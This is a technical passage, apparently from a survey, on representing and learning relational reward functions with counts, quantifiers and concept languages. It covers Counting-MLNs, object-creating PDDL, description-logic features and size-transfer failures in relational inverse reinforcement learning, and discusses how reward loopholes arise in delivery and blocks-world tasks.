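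Some clauses have true groundings that a designer might not expect. An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so Ordered(x) → In(x, Paris) is true of everything that nobody ordered. With three ordered boxes and seven lamps, all in London, it has seven true groundings, one for each lamp, and cancelling the order for a box adds another. The conjunction Ordered(x) ∧ In(x, Paris) has none until an ordered box arrives in Paris. When a clause has several variables, the number of true groundings can grow faster than the number of objects. If a utility rewards pairs of boxes in the same city, through BoxIn(b, c) ∧ BoxIn(b′, c), then n boxes in one city have n² true groundings, which is 9 for three boxes and 2,500 for fifty. A similar imbalance arises in models that only predict. *Fast Learning of Relational Dependency Networks* gives the example of predicting a film's genre, where 70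 actresses contribute 70 terms and the country of origin contributes one.

Nath and Domingos apply their networks to viral marketing, in which a company chooses whom to advertise to in a social network. Buys(x) has a positive utility and MarketTo(x) a negative one, so the total utility is the profit per buyer times the number of buyers, minus the cost per person times the number of people targeted. A linear count suits this objective because each sale is worth the same to the company. On real data with 75,000 users, their approximate algorithm performed competitively with methods designed for this problem. The model included the utilities, so the program did not have to learn them.

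*Extended Lifted Inference with Joint Formulas* (Apsel and Brafman, 2012) builds on these networks and, to speed up exact computation, lets a utility depend on a histogram, which records how many members of a class have each value. Fifty boxes that are each delivered or undelivered have over 10¹⁵ combinations but only 51 histograms. A table with one utility per histogram can encode any function of k, including thresholds. But a table for three boxes has four rows, and it doesn't determine the other 47 needed for fifty boxes.

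### Rules that compare counts

Nath and Richardson (2012), in *Counting-MLNs*, add counts to the formulas of Markov logic. In their notation, #b[BoxIn(b, Paris)] is the number of boxes in Paris, and a formula can compare such counts with each other or with fixed numbers. "At least three boxes delivered" becomes #b[BoxIn(b, Paris)] ≥ 3, and "at least half" becomes

#b[BoxIn(b, Paris)] ≥ #b[¬BoxIn(b, Paris)],

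which has the same length for any number of boxes.

They tested this language on Crossblock, a puzzle in which the player clears blocks from a grid by drawing horizontal or vertical lines. Each line must cross out a fixed number of blocks, which depends on the level. The learning program received only two predicates, one for the squares that contain a block and one for the squares that the player's move clears. Standard programs for learning Markov logic either found no rules or found rules that did worse than random play. The counting version found rules such as this one for a row x:

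#y[Square(x, y)] ≥ #y[Clear(x, y)] + #y[Clear(x, y)], or #y[Clear(x, y)] ≥ #y[Square(x, y)].

A move should clear either at most half of the row or all of it. If each line must cross three blocks, clearing three of six leaves three for another line, but clearing three of five leaves two that only vertical lines can remove. The rule contains no numbers, so it applies to rows of any length.

Nath and Richardson used 50 levels with grids from 3 × 2 to 15 × 15. In each of five random splits, they trained on 40 levels and tested on the other 10. Their learner imitated winning games produced either by random play or by Branavan and colleagues' earlier program, which follows written instructions.

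| Player | Use of written instructions | Levels won |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rules, learned from the instruction-following program | In training only | 72% |
| Counting rules, learned from random winning games | None | 62% |
| Instruction-following program | In training and testing | 52% |
| Branavan and colleagues' version without instructions | None | 34% |
| Random moves | None | 13% |

The first player beat its own teacher by a statistically significant 20 percentage points. Nath and Richardson attribute this to overfitting by the teacher, which had over 9,000 weights, while the counting rules averaged fewer than ten. The second player's 10-point lead over the instruction-following program was not significant. These results show that comparing counts can help a program play levels it has not seen, but they are weak evidence about size transfer, because the random splits mixed grid sizes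 in training and testing. The program also learned a policy rather than a utility, so the experiment does not show that a utility with counts can be recovered from behaviour.

### Empty classes

If an instance has no boxes, "every box is in Paris" is true, because no box is a counterexample. "Some box is in Paris" is false, and the number of boxes in Paris is 0. The average arrival time is 0/0, which is undefined, and there is no minimum or maximum. A class can be empty even in a large instance. If none of fifty boxes is fragile, "every fragile box is upright" is true in every state, so demonstrations in that instance provide no evidence for or against it.

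Joshi, Kersting and Khardon define an aggregator only for a non-empty set of values. Their diagrams can end a path at a "discard" marker, which leaves that assignment out of the aggregate. This helps when other objects are present. If three boxes are in Paris and seven lamps are in London, a diagram that gives each box in Paris 1 and each lamp 0 has an average of 0.3, even though every box has arrived. If the diagram discards the lamps, the average is 1. But in a state without boxes, it discards every assignment and has no value, and their definition excludes diagrams for which this can happen. A designer who wants this average must therefore guarantee at least one box in every instance or choose a default value.

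A default of 1 treats a day without orders as a success, as "all" does, and a default of 0 treats it as a failure. Requiring at least one box, as in ∃b Box(b) ∧ ∀b (Box(b) → In(b, Paris)), also makes the empty day a failure. If the agent cannot change whether there are boxes, the choice doesn't affect its behaviour, because every plan for that day receives the same reward. The choice does affect comparisons between days, such as average performance over a year. If the agent can empty the class, the default can change which plan is best.

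### Actions that create or destroy members

Standard PDDL fixes the set of objects for the whole plan. *Planning with Object Creation* (Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) extends it so that actions can add and remove objects. In its example, a logistics company can buy a truck, which creates a new object at its headquarters, or sell all the trucks in another city, which removes them. Each state has its own set of objects, and removing an object also removes the atoms about it. The planner checks the goal against the objects that exist in the final state.

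Suppose the delivery domain gains two such actions: make, which creates a box in any city, and scrap, which removes a box. The agent starts with three of its five boxes in Paris.

| Change | Boxes in Paris | All | Some | Exactly 4 | Count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Deliver one box | 4 of 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Make one box in Paris | 4 of 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
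| Scrap the two undelivered boxes | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Scrap all five boxes | 0 of 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The count rewards a new box in Paris as much as a delivered one, and there is no limit to how many the agent can make. With γ = 0.9, having five boxes in Paris from the start gives a discounted return of 50, while starting with none and making one there at every step gives 90. Under "all" and the average, scrapping the two undelivered boxes earns the same reward as delivering them, without the journey. Making boxes in Paris also raises the average, but more slowly. "All" is satisfied even if the agent scraps every box.

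The same problem arises with a fixed set of objects if the agent can change which of them belong to the class. An agent with access to the order system can satisfy "every ordered box is in Paris" by cancelling the orders for the boxes still in London, which removes those boxes from the class.

One remedy is to fix the class at the start. The designer marks the original boxes with a permanent predicate, stores their number n₀, and sets the reward to the number of marked boxes in Paris divided by n₀. New boxes are unmarked and add no reward, and scrapping an undelivered box leaves the reward at 3/5. The stored number is needed because, in the semantics of Corrêa and colleagues, "every marked box is in Paris" applies only to marked boxes that still exist, so scrapping the two undelivered boxes would make it true. However, the reward no longer follows real changes in the task. Delivering an order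 that arrives during the plan adds no reward, and an order that the customer withdraws still counts as undelivered. If the reward requires all n₀ boxes to arrive, losing one by accident makes it unattainable, and the agent then has no reason to deliver the rest.

The designer could instead update the class only when the customer adds or withdraws an order. The model then has to record who caused each change, and the agent can still manipulate the reward if it can influence the customer.

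A penalty for each scrapped box keeps the action available for damaged goods, but it is hard to choose one penalty that works for all instances. If the agent receives the average once, at the end, scrapping one undelivered box raises the reward by 0.15 when 3 of 5 boxes are in Paris, but by only 0.012 when 30 of 50 are. A penalty of 0.05 is therefore enough to deter scrapping in the larger instance but not in the smaller one. Removing the scrap action avoids having to choose a penalty, but then the agent cannot clear away a broken box even when everyone wants it to.

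A designer can also keep to standard PDDL by declaring every object that might exist and using a predicate to mark those that exist now. Corrêa and colleagues describe someone who declares 1,000 trucks because he does not know how many he needs, when the best plan uses 11. The unused trucks slow the search, and in Corrêa and colleagues' experiments, their extended planning program performed better when it could create objects than with such workarounds. Quantifiers must also be limited to objects that exist now, since "every truck is at headquarters" would otherwise include trucks that nobody has bought.

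Planning becomes undecidable when actions can add new objects to the class. Corrêa and colleagues prove that a search will find a plan if one exists, but that no algorithm can recognise every task that has no plan. The problem becomes decidable if there is a limit on the length of the plan or on the number of objects in any state. Without such a limit, Corrêa's *Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable* shows, the problem remains undecidable even if actions cannot delete atoms, a restriction that planning researchers often use to simplify tasks.

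## Concept languages and what they can express

A quantifier or aggregator needs a class of objects to range over. In the examples so far, a designer chose this class, such as boxes, ordered boxes or blocks. A program that learns a reward must find the class without a designer, so it needs candidates to choose from. Concept languages, also known as description logics, build these candidates from the predicates of a planning domain. Their expressions have a meaning in every state of every instance, so a class learned from instances with three boxes is also defined in instances with fifty.

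### Concepts, roles and constructors

A concept picks out a set of objects in each state, and a role picks out a set of pairs of objects. Predicates with one argument, such as Box, are primitive concepts, and predicates with two arguments, such as BoxIn, are primitive roles. ⊤ is the concept that contains every object, and {Paris} is the concept that contains only Paris. Constructors build further concepts and roles from these. In the table, O is the set of objects in the instance, and C(s) and R(s) are the sets that concept C and role R pick out in state s.

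| Constructor | Notation | Meaning in state s | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | ¬C | the objects of O outside C(s) | ¬C(x) |
| Intersection | C ⊓ D | C(s) ∩ D(s) | C(x) ∧ D(x) |
| Related to some member of C | ∃R.C | every x with (x, y) in R(s) for at least one y in C(s) | ∃y (R(x, y) ∧ C(y)) |
| Related only to members of C | ∀R.C | every x such that all y with (x, y) in R(s) are in C(s) | ∀y (R(x, y) → C(y)) |
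| Equal roles | R = S | every x that R and S relate to the same objects | ∀y (R(x, y) ↔ S(x, y)) |
| Inverse | R⁻¹ | every (y, x) with (x, y) in R(s) | R(y, x) |
| Transitive closure | R⁺ | every (x, y) linked by a chain of one or more R-steps | none |

The expressions ∃R.C and ∀R.C denote classes, even though they contain quantifier symbols. For example, ∃BoxIn.{Paris} is the class of boxes in Paris, while ∃b BoxIn(b, Paris) is a statement that is true when at least one such box exists.

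A program evaluates a concept from the inside out. Take the three-box instance with box1, box2 and the truck in London and box3 in Paris, and the concept ∃BoxIn.(∃TruckIn⁻¹.⊤), "in a city that has a truck":

1. TruckIn contains the pair (truck1, London), so TruckIn⁻¹ contains (London, truck1).
2. ∃TruckIn⁻¹.⊤ is therefore {London}.
3. The boxes that BoxIn relates to London are box1 and box2, so the whole concept picks out {box1, box2}.

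The constructor ∀R.C is easier to misuse. ∀BoxIn.{Paris} contains box3, but it also contains truck1, London and Paris, because BoxIn doesn't relate those three to anything. Intersecting it with Box removes those three, but a box on a truck would still belong to the class, since loading a box deletes its BoxIn atom.

### The well-placed block

Martín and Geffner (2004), in *Learning Generalized Policies from Planning Examples Using Concept Languages*, used these constructors to learn rules for the blocks world. An important class there is the well-placed blocks. A block is well placed if it is on the right block, or on the floor if it belongs there, and every block beneath it is also well placed. Even if a block is on the right block, it is not well placed when the tower below is wrong, because the tower has to be taken apart.

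The construction starts from two versions of the same role. The role on_s contains the pairs for which "on" holds in the current state, and on_g contains the pairs for which it holds in the goal, like BoxIn_g in the delivery task. The concept then takes four steps:

1. Same = (on_s = on_g) picks out the objects that rest on the same thing in the state and in the goal.
2. on_g⁺ relates each block to everything below it in the goal. If the goal puts a on b and b on c, on_g contains (a, b) and (b, c), and on_g⁺ also contains (a, c).
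3. ∀on_g⁺.Same picks out the objects for which everything below them in the goal belongs to Same.
4. WellPlaced = Block ⊓ Same ⊓ ∀on_g⁺.Same.

The floor rests on nothing in either version, so it belongs to Same, and the intersection with Block removes it at the end.

Suppose the goal is a single tower of four blocks, d, c, b and a (all towers are listed from the floor up). In the current state, d is alone on the floor beside a tower of c, b and a. A second instance has six blocks, and its goal adds a second tower of f and e. Its current state has one tower of d, c, f and e and another of b and a.

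| Instance | Block | Now on | Goal: on | In Same | All below it in the goal in Same | Well placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | a | b | b | yes | no | no |
| | b | c | c | yes | no | no |
| | c | floor | d | no | yes | no |
| | d | floor | floor | yes | yes | yes |
| Six blocks | a | b | b | yes | no | no |
| | b | floor | c | no | yes | no |
| | c | d | d | yes | yes | yes |
| | d | floor | floor | yes | yes | yes |
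| | e | f | f | yes | no | no |
| | f | c | floor | no | yes | no |

Neither Same nor ∀on_g⁺.Same alone defines the well-placed blocks. In the four-block state, Same includes a and b, although they stand on the misplaced block c. ∀on_g⁺.Same includes c, because the closure starts one step below a block and so leaves out the block's own position. Martín and Geffner read ∀on_g⁺.Same alone as "well placed" in one of their learned rules, but under their printed definition of the closure it also includes misplaced blocks.

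### From a class to a number

The size of a concept's extension, |C(s)|, is a numerical feature. For WellPlaced, it is 1 in the four-block state and 2 in the six-block state. The feature has a value in every instance, since even an empty extension has size 0. If the concept contains no names, renaming objects does not change the value. The feature can serve as φᵢ in the weighted sum, with one weight for the class. The condition "all blocks are well placed" is true exactly when |Block ⊓ ¬WellPlaced| is 0. A count still grows with the instance, so the distinction between counts and shares still applies.

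The training sample can determine whether a concept becomes a numerical or a Boolean feature. In *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans*, Bonet, Francès and Geffner (2018) use the number of objects that satisfy a concept as a feature only if that number exceeds 1 in some sampled state. Otherwise, the feature is 1 if any object satisfies the concept and 0 if none does. In a sample with one truck, the feature for "trucks that carry a box" is therefore Boolean. If an expert values every loaded truck, a reward with this feature fits the sample, but with ten trucks it gives the same value to one loaded truck as to ten.

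Bonet and colleagues also use distance features, which matter in tasks with movement. A distance feature is the length of the shortest chain of role steps from a member of one concept to a member of another, such as the number of roads between a truck's city and the nearest city with an undelivered box. If no such chain exists, the distance is undefined, so a designer who wants a value in every instance has to choose one for that case.

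### Searching for the right class

A learning program can list concepts in order of complexity, which is roughly the number of grammar rules needed to build them. It starts with the primitive concepts and roles, applies each constructor to what it has, and repeats this up to a limit. Even short expressions can describe useful classes, as the well-placed block example shows.

The number of concepts grows exponentially with the size limit. Martín and Geffner found several million concepts of size up to 7 in the blocks world, too many for their program, and kept a subset of 240,381. Later programs discard any concept that picks out the same objects as an earlier one in every sampled state. Using this method with a size limit of 8, Bonet and colleagues obtained between 130 and 657 features for each of four tasks.

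This pruning is risky when the new instances differ from the sample. Suppose every box in the training instances is bound for Paris. Then ∃BoxIn.{Paris}, "in Paris", and Box ⊓ (BoxIn = BoxIn_g), "a box at its destination", pick out the same boxes in every sampled state. The program keeps only the first because it is shorter, and a reward built from it is wrong when a box has to go to London. Martín and Geffner, who proposed this kind of pruning as future work, acknowledged that it is not sound.

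An alternative is to search for first-order rules with variables. Martín and Geffner compare their method with earlier work by Roni Khardon, whose program learned rules such as "if x is held, y is clear and in place, and x belongs on y in the goal, then stack x on y". A program that lists such rules has to choose the variables in every condition. With three variables, there are nine ways to fill in on(·, ·) and 81 ways to fill in two such conditions, many of which differ only in the variables' names. The concept ∃on.∃on.Block, "on something that is on a block", has no variables to choose.

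Khardon's rules are also existential, meaning that a rule applies if some objects meet its conditions. Such rules can't express a universal condition like "everything below y is in the right place", so Khardon supplied "in place" and three other predicates by hand. The concept learner could build the corresponding class itself.

| Learner | Training instances | Success on larger instances |
|---|---|---|
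| Khardon's first-order rules | 4,800 with 8 blocks | 60% with 15 blocks, 48% with 20 |
| Martín and Geffner's concept rules | 50 with 5 blocks | 99.6% with 15 blocks, 99.0% with 25 |

The difference is large, but the concept language may not explain all of it, because Martín and Geffner also gave their learner all the optimal actions in each training state. Concepts are also limited. Each one describes a single object, while a rule with variables can describe how several objects are related, and Martín and Geffner had to limit their experiments to actions with one argument.

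### Two variables, counting and reachability

The formulas for the constructors, apart from transitive closure, never need more than two variables, however deeply a program nests them. "On a truck that is in a city" is ∃BoxOn.(∃TruckIn.City), or

∃y ( BoxOn(x, y) ∧ ∃x ( TruckIn(y, x) ∧ City(x) ) ).

The inner ∃x reuses the name x for the city, which is harmless because that part of the formula no longer refers to the box. Logicians call first-order logic with two variables FO², or C² if it also has the counting quantifiers ∃≥n ("there are at least n").

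Bonet and Geffner, in *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025), state that features from description-logic grammars and graph neural networks can express no more than C². But one of their examples, ∃on⁺.clear_g, which describes the blocks above a block that must be clear in the goal, uses transitive closure, which no first-order formula can define for every number of objects. Geffner and Bonet are more precise, placing the core grammar within FO² and transitive closure beyond it.

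The two accounts are consistent about which states the features can tell apart when closure appears only inside ∃R⁺.C or ∀R⁺.C. In any particular finite state, a long nested expression, "one step from C, or two steps from C, and so on", can replace ∃R⁺.C and needs only two variables. C² can therefore separate every pair of states that closure used this way can separate, but closure provides a single expression that works for states of every size.

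A nested expression of fixed length can fail as soon as the tower grows. Suppose a learner without transitive closure uses

Block ⊓ Same ⊓ ∀on_g.(Same ⊓ ∀on_g.(Same ⊓ ∀on_g.Same)),

which checks a block and the next three objects below it in the goal. With four blocks, this matches WellPlaced exactly. Now let the goal be a tower of six blocks, numbered from the bottom, and let blocks 2 to 6 form a tower on the floor beside block 1. Only block 1 is well placed. The nested expression also includes block 6, because it checks blocks 6, 5, 4 and 3 but stops before the misplaced block 2. A preference for short expressions helps here, since the version with closure is both shorter and correct.

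The core grammar cannot express everything C² can, because it has no counting constructor. Suppose four boxes are in two cities, with nothing else to distinguish the boxes or the cities. C² can define "a city with at least three boxes", which picks out one city if the split is three and one, and none if it is two and two. Each concept built from the core constructors has the same number of members in both splits, so these concepts cannot express a reward for full loads of three. Martín and Geffner mention number restrictions, which would add counting, as a possible extension.

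### When two states must receive the same reward

Some states differ even though no C² formula can distinguish them. For example, a state may have two boxes, two trucks and two cities, with box1 on truck1 and bound for London, and box2 on truck2 and bound for Paris.

- State A: truck1 is in London and truck2 is in Paris.
- State B: truck1 is in Paris and truck2 is in London.

In state A, both boxes have reached their destination cities and only need unloading. In state B, both are in the wrong city. If the intended reward is one point for each box in its destination city, on or off a truck, it is 2 in state A and 0 in state B.

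Without city names, every concept in the core grammar has the same size in both states. In each state, every box is on one truck and bound for one city, every truck carries one box and is in one city, and every city contains one truck and is the destination of one box. A concept that contains one of the boxes therefore contains both, and the same is true of the trucks and the cities. Transitive closure of the primitive roles adds nothing, because none of them forms a chain of two steps.

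The 1-WL colouring algorithm confirms this for C². It gives each object a colour for its type, then repeatedly refines that colour using the colours of its neighbours. In states A and B, it stops with one colour for boxes, one for trucks and one for cities. Geffner and Bonet cite the theorem that two graphs end up with the same colours exactly when no C² formula distinguishes them. Drexler and colleagues compare such colourings with an exact test of whether two states differ only in the names of their objects. They report that in certain domains, the distinctions the colourings miss prevent a program from learning any general policy.

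A reward is a function of its features, so if φᵢ(A) = φᵢ(B) for every feature, then R(A) = R(B). This holds whatever the weights are, and even if the function is not a weighted sum. More demonstrations do not change this. A learner trained on both states equally often to minimise squared error gives each a reward of 1, which is wrong for both. An agent in state B then gains no reward by driving both trucks to the right cities.

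The problem may not appear in small training instances. With a single truck, "loaded boxes whose truck is in their destination city" is the same class as "loaded boxes whose destination city has a truck in it", which two variables can express:

∃BoxOn.⊤ ⊓ ∃BoxIn_g.(∃TruckIn⁻¹.⊤).

A learner trained only on demonstrations with one truck can adopt this concept and fit all of them. In state B, which has two trucks, the concept contains both boxes because each destination has a truck in it, but the wrong one.

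Names would separate the states, since "bound for Paris and on a truck in Paris" has one member in state A and none in state B. But each city would need its own concept, and a new city would have none, just as box4 had no weight. A better remedy is composition, written R∘S, which relates x to y if R relates x to some z and S relates that z to y. The role BoxOn∘TruckIn relates a loaded box to the city its truck is in, so Box ⊓ (BoxOn∘TruckIn = BoxIn_g) has two members in state A and none in state B. This concept's formula needs a third variable for the truck. Martín and Geffner's grammar includes composition, but they left it out of their experiments to keep the number of concepts manageable.

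A designer can also add the composed relation to the states as a new predicate. Geffner and Bonet report that this raised the success rate of a graph neural network on Logistics, a standard delivery domain, from 60% to 100%. But the designer has to know which relation is missing.

Bonet and Geffner tried to learn general policies for 34 planning domains, with up to about 260,000 features per domain, and failed in 14. Three of these failures were timeouts. In the other eleven domains, the policy had to include some step that changed none of the available features. Bonet and Geffner believe that in most of these eleven, more complex expressions from the same grammar would not help, because the necessary features lie outside C².

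Those eleven failures concern policies, and a reward may need fewer distinctions. A feature that stays the same across a step cannot change the reward there, but the reward does not have to change at every useful step. If the agent is rewarded only when both boxes are unloaded at their destinations, states A and B should both receive 0, and the core grammar can express that reward. A policy still has to distinguish A from B, because the agent should unload in one and drive in the other.

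### Preferences as weighted concepts

Some researchers attach utilities directly to concepts. Acar (2014), in *Computing Subjective Expected Utility using Probabilistic Description Logics*, defines a "utility box" as a list of concepts, each with a number for how much the decision-maker values it. The probability that an option satisfies each concept comes from separate background knowledge. The option's expected utility is the sum of the concepts' values, each multiplied by the lowest probability that this knowledge guarantees.

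In Acar's example, an employer chooses between Alice and Bob. The background knowledge includes rules such as "every Australian is fluent in English" and "anyone who has studied mathematics is technically skilled with probability at least 0.9".

| Concept | Value | Alice: probability | Alice: utility | Bob: probability | Bob: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technically skilled | 90 | 0.4 | 36 | 0.9 | 81 |
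| Fluent in English | 70 | 1 | 70 | 0.7 | 49 |
| Smart | 55 | 0.8 | 44 | 0.5 | 27.5 |
| Friendly | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | none known | 0 |
| Reliable | 60 | 1 | 60 | none known | 0 |
| Total | | | 226 | | 157.5 |

The employer prefers Alice. Bob receives nothing for friendliness or reliability because the employer knows nothing about either, so his total is a lower bound. The planning tasks above have no such unknowns, because every atom that is not in the state is false.

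Concepts can also express preferences for combinations. Acar gives technical skill a value of 20, fluency 30 and their intersection 70. Since the values add up, a candidate who certainly has both skills is worth 120, more than the 50 for the two skills separately. If a second skill added little to the first, the intersection would need a negative value. Acar excludes negative values for simplicity, but notes that a designer can drop this restriction.

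In Acar's definition, a criterion counts once if at least one individual in the option satisfies it. Additional individuals that satisfy it don't change the utility, so a designer who wants to reward each delivered box has to multiply the value by |C(s)|.

Acar assumes that the decision-maker's values are already known, so the program only adds them up. Acar also reviews earlier work by Ragone and colleagues, which uses weighted concepts to represent preferences in two-party negotiations, without probabilities. Xie and colleagues instead learn a utility from demonstrations, using a modified concept grammar.

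## Learning a relational reward from demonstrations, and why one size is not enough

A learning program can build candidate rewards from lifted expressions and use demonstrations to help choose among them. Munzer and colleagues built such a program in 2015, called relational cascaded supervised IRL (RCSI), and describe it as the first approach to IRL in relational domains. Earlier relational programs also learned from demonstrations, but they learned policies rather than rewards. RCSI returns a lifted decision tree, which gives a reward for any number of objects. In one of their two test tasks, however, rewards learned with a single number of objects were often wrong for other numbers.

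RCSI extends a method that Klein and colleagues published in 2013, which divides the problem into two ordinary prediction tasks. RCSI first learns to predict the expert's actions, then computes reward values from those predictions and fits a function to them. Unlike most IRL algorithms, it does not solve a new MDP for every candidate reward.

### From actions to reward values

RCSI works with the action-value function Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies a version of the Bellman equation,

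Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over b of Q(s′, b),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q.

The program first trains a classifier on the demonstrations, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The classifier gives each action a score q(s, a) and predicts the action with the highest score. Munzer and colleagues train it with an adapted version of the algorithm from *Imitation Learning in Relational Domains*, by Natarajan, Joshi and colleagues. The algorithm adds up the outputs of several small relational trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Munzer and colleagues use ten trees with a maximum depth of four.

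An optimal policy maximises Q and the classifier maximises q, so the program treats q as the optimal action-value function of some unknown reward. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives that reward:

R(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over b of q(s′, b).

If the classifier predicts the expert's actions well, those actions are nearly optimal under R. When the program does not know the probabilities P, it uses recorded transitions instead. A transition from sᵢ to sᵢ′ through action aᵢ provides one sample,

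rᵢ = q(sᵢ, aᵢ) − γ max over b of q(sᵢ′, b),

which equals R(sᵢ, aᵢ) on average. The expert rarely shows what bad actions lead to, so the program also needs transitions with random actions.

These samples can be hard to fit, because the classifier only has to rank the actions within each state and the general level of the scores can vary from state to state. The program therefore adds a number t(s) to the scores of all the actions in state s. This does not change which action is best, but it does change the reward:

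R_t(s, a) = R(s, a) + t(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) t(s′).

The technique is called reward shaping. Munzer and colleagues choose t so that the reward samples have low entropy, which roughly means that a few distinct values account for most of them. A regression tree predicts one number per leaf, so it fits such samples more easily. A general-purpose optimiser searches for t, which needs values only for the states in the data.

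In an instance with two blocks, a and b, the expert wants both on the floor. The discount factor is 0.9, and the second column lists the classifier's scores. Shaping adds 6 to the scores when both blocks are on the floor and 8 when b is on a.

| State and action | q | Reward from q | q + t | Reward from q + t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the floor: wait | 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 |
| Both on the floor: put b on a | 3.1 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 1 |
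| b on a: put b on the floor | 1 | −2.6 | 9 | 0 |
| b on a: wait | 0.1 | −0.8 | 8.1 | 0 |

Before shaping, the four transitions all have different rewards, and the highest goes to an action the expert avoids. After shaping, the reward is 1 when both blocks are on the floor and 0 otherwise, so a tree with one test can represent it. But low entropy does not uniquely determine the reward. Subtracting 3 from only the scores on the floor also produces two values, 0.1 for each of the expert's actions and −0.8 for the others. If the four transitions are equally common in the data, both shaped rewards have the same entropy, even though the first rewards a state and the second rewards copying the expert.

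Finally, a program called TILDE fits a regression tree to the shaped samples. Each test in a TILDE tree is an atom with variables, such as on(X, Y), and tests further down a branch can reuse those variables. Munzer and colleagues also allow tests that count, such as how many blocks are clear.

### Results in the blocks world

Munzer and colleagues tested RCSI on the "stack" and "unstack" tasks, using an optimal policy for each task as the expert. Each demonstration started in a random state and ended when the expert first chose to wait. Their standard data set had 15 demonstrations and 300 random transitions, and they repeated each experiment 100 times. To evaluate the learned reward, they computed the best policy for it and compared the true reward that this policy and the expert collected from 1,000 states. Reward shaping improved the results for every amount of data they tried.

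"Stack" lost almost no performance when the number of blocks changed between training and testing. "Unstack" did clearly worse when all the training instances had the same number of blocks (four, five or six). But a reward learned from a mixture of four-block and five-block instances transferred successfully to six blocks.

The mixture also worked for instances with 15 blocks, which have about 6.6 × 10¹³ states. On these instances, Munzer and colleagues sampled states and measured the share in which every action optimal under the learned reward was also optimal for the expert.

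| Training instances | Stack | Unstack |
|---|---|---|
| 15 blocks, with 1,000 random transitions | at most 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| 4 and 5 blocks, with reward trees of depth 2 | over 0.98 | over 0.98 |

Learning on small instances therefore worked better than learning at the target size. One reason is that the action-value function for "stack" is very complex with 15 blocks, and the classifier reached only about 0.8. Limiting the tree to depth 2 did not help in that case, since it removed important parts of the reward.

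Munzer and colleagues also gave the rewards learned on small instances to a planner. In over 95% of its 15-block plans for each task, the agent reached the goal within 40 steps and stayed there for at least four. The rewards transferred well to the larger size, but the test covered only two all-or-nothing tasks in one domain, with an error-free expert and predicates that suited both tasks.

### Four clear blocks

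The learned trees show why "unstack" failed. In most cases, Munzer and colleagues found one of two rewards. One was high when a particular number of blocks were clear (four, five or six, depending on the training instances). The other was high when no block was on another. With four blocks, "four blocks are clear" and "no block is on another" are true in exactly the same state.

To see why, note that every tower has one clear block, at the top, and one block on the floor, at the bottom. The number of clear blocks is therefore the number of towers, and with n blocks,

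clear blocks + blocks on another block = n.

If there are four blocks in total, having four clear blocks means that no block is on another, but if there are five, it means that one block is on another. The table shows how many arrangements satisfy four conditions for different numbers of blocks.

| Condition | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrangement | 13 | 73 | 501 | 4,051 |
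| No block is on a block | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four blocks are clear | 0 | 1 | 20 | 300 |
| One block is clear | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |
| Three blocks are on a block | 0 | 24 | 240 | 1,200 |

Given six blocks and the reward "four blocks are clear", an agent builds or keeps four towers and then waits. There are 300 such arrangements, and none satisfies the expert's goal. Given three blocks, the agent can never earn the reward, so it has no reason to move anything.

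"Stack" avoids this problem because a single tower has one clear block however tall it is, so the condition "one block is clear" is right for any number of blocks, not just the numbers in the training instances. The tree that Munzer and colleagues print for five blocks gives its highest value to waiting when only one block is clear, and lower values to putting blocks on the floor.

"Stack" also has a size-specific condition. With four blocks, "three blocks are on a block" is equivalent to "one block is clear", but with five it is not. Munzer and colleagues do not report any tree that used this condition. The choice of predicates may be the reason, since a tree can count clear blocks with one atom, clear(X), but needs two, on(X, Y) and block(Y), to find blocks on other blocks. A learner that favours the single atom gets "stack" right at every size but "unstack" right at only one. If the domain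 had a predicate for "on a block" and none for "clear", the results for the two tasks might well have been reversed.

### Why demonstrations cannot settle the choice

The same difficulty arises for any IRL method, and the argument for this has two premises:

1. If two rewards have the same value in every state of the demonstrated instances, the same actions are optimal under both, so an expert with either reward produces the same demonstrations.
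2. For any finite set of demonstrated sizes, there are rewards that agree at all of those sizes and disagree at another.

The demonstrations therefore fit such rewards equally well, and whatever leads a program to choose one of them comes from outside the data. Munzer and colleagues conclude the same for "unstack", writing that the system must choose "based on hidden hypotheses". The two rewards are the same function on instances with four blocks, so adding more data from those instances does not help, whether it comes from demonstrations, random transitions, or an expert whose mistakes reveal how much each action is worth.

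The second premise depends on which rewards the program can express. If its language contained "no block is on a block" but had no way to count to four, this ambiguity would disappear. But then the program could not learn from an expert who actually wants four towers, perhaps because there are four shelves to put them on.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate this kind of ambiguity from a harmless one. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding the same constant in every state, never changes what an agent should do in any environment. They call this representational unidentifiability, and they also put the reward of zero everywhere in this category. Experimental unidentifiability means that two rewards fit the observed behaviour but lead to different behaviour in other environments. In their example, an agent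 in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. Its paths do not reveal whether square y is also rewarding until someone moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y.

### What a second size rules out

With five blocks, an agent that wants four clear blocks stops when one block is still on another, but the expert goes on to move that block to the floor. Demonstrations with both four and five blocks therefore rule out "four blocks are clear". They do not rule out this condition:

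(there are exactly four blocks and four are clear) or (there are exactly five blocks and five are clear).

The condition is true in the right states at both sizes and false in every state with six blocks. If the designer adds demonstrations with six blocks, a condition with a third case can fit those too and still fail at other sizes, and the same is true for any finite list of sizes. Demonstrations at several sizes therefore rule out many wrong rewards but cannot rule out all of them.

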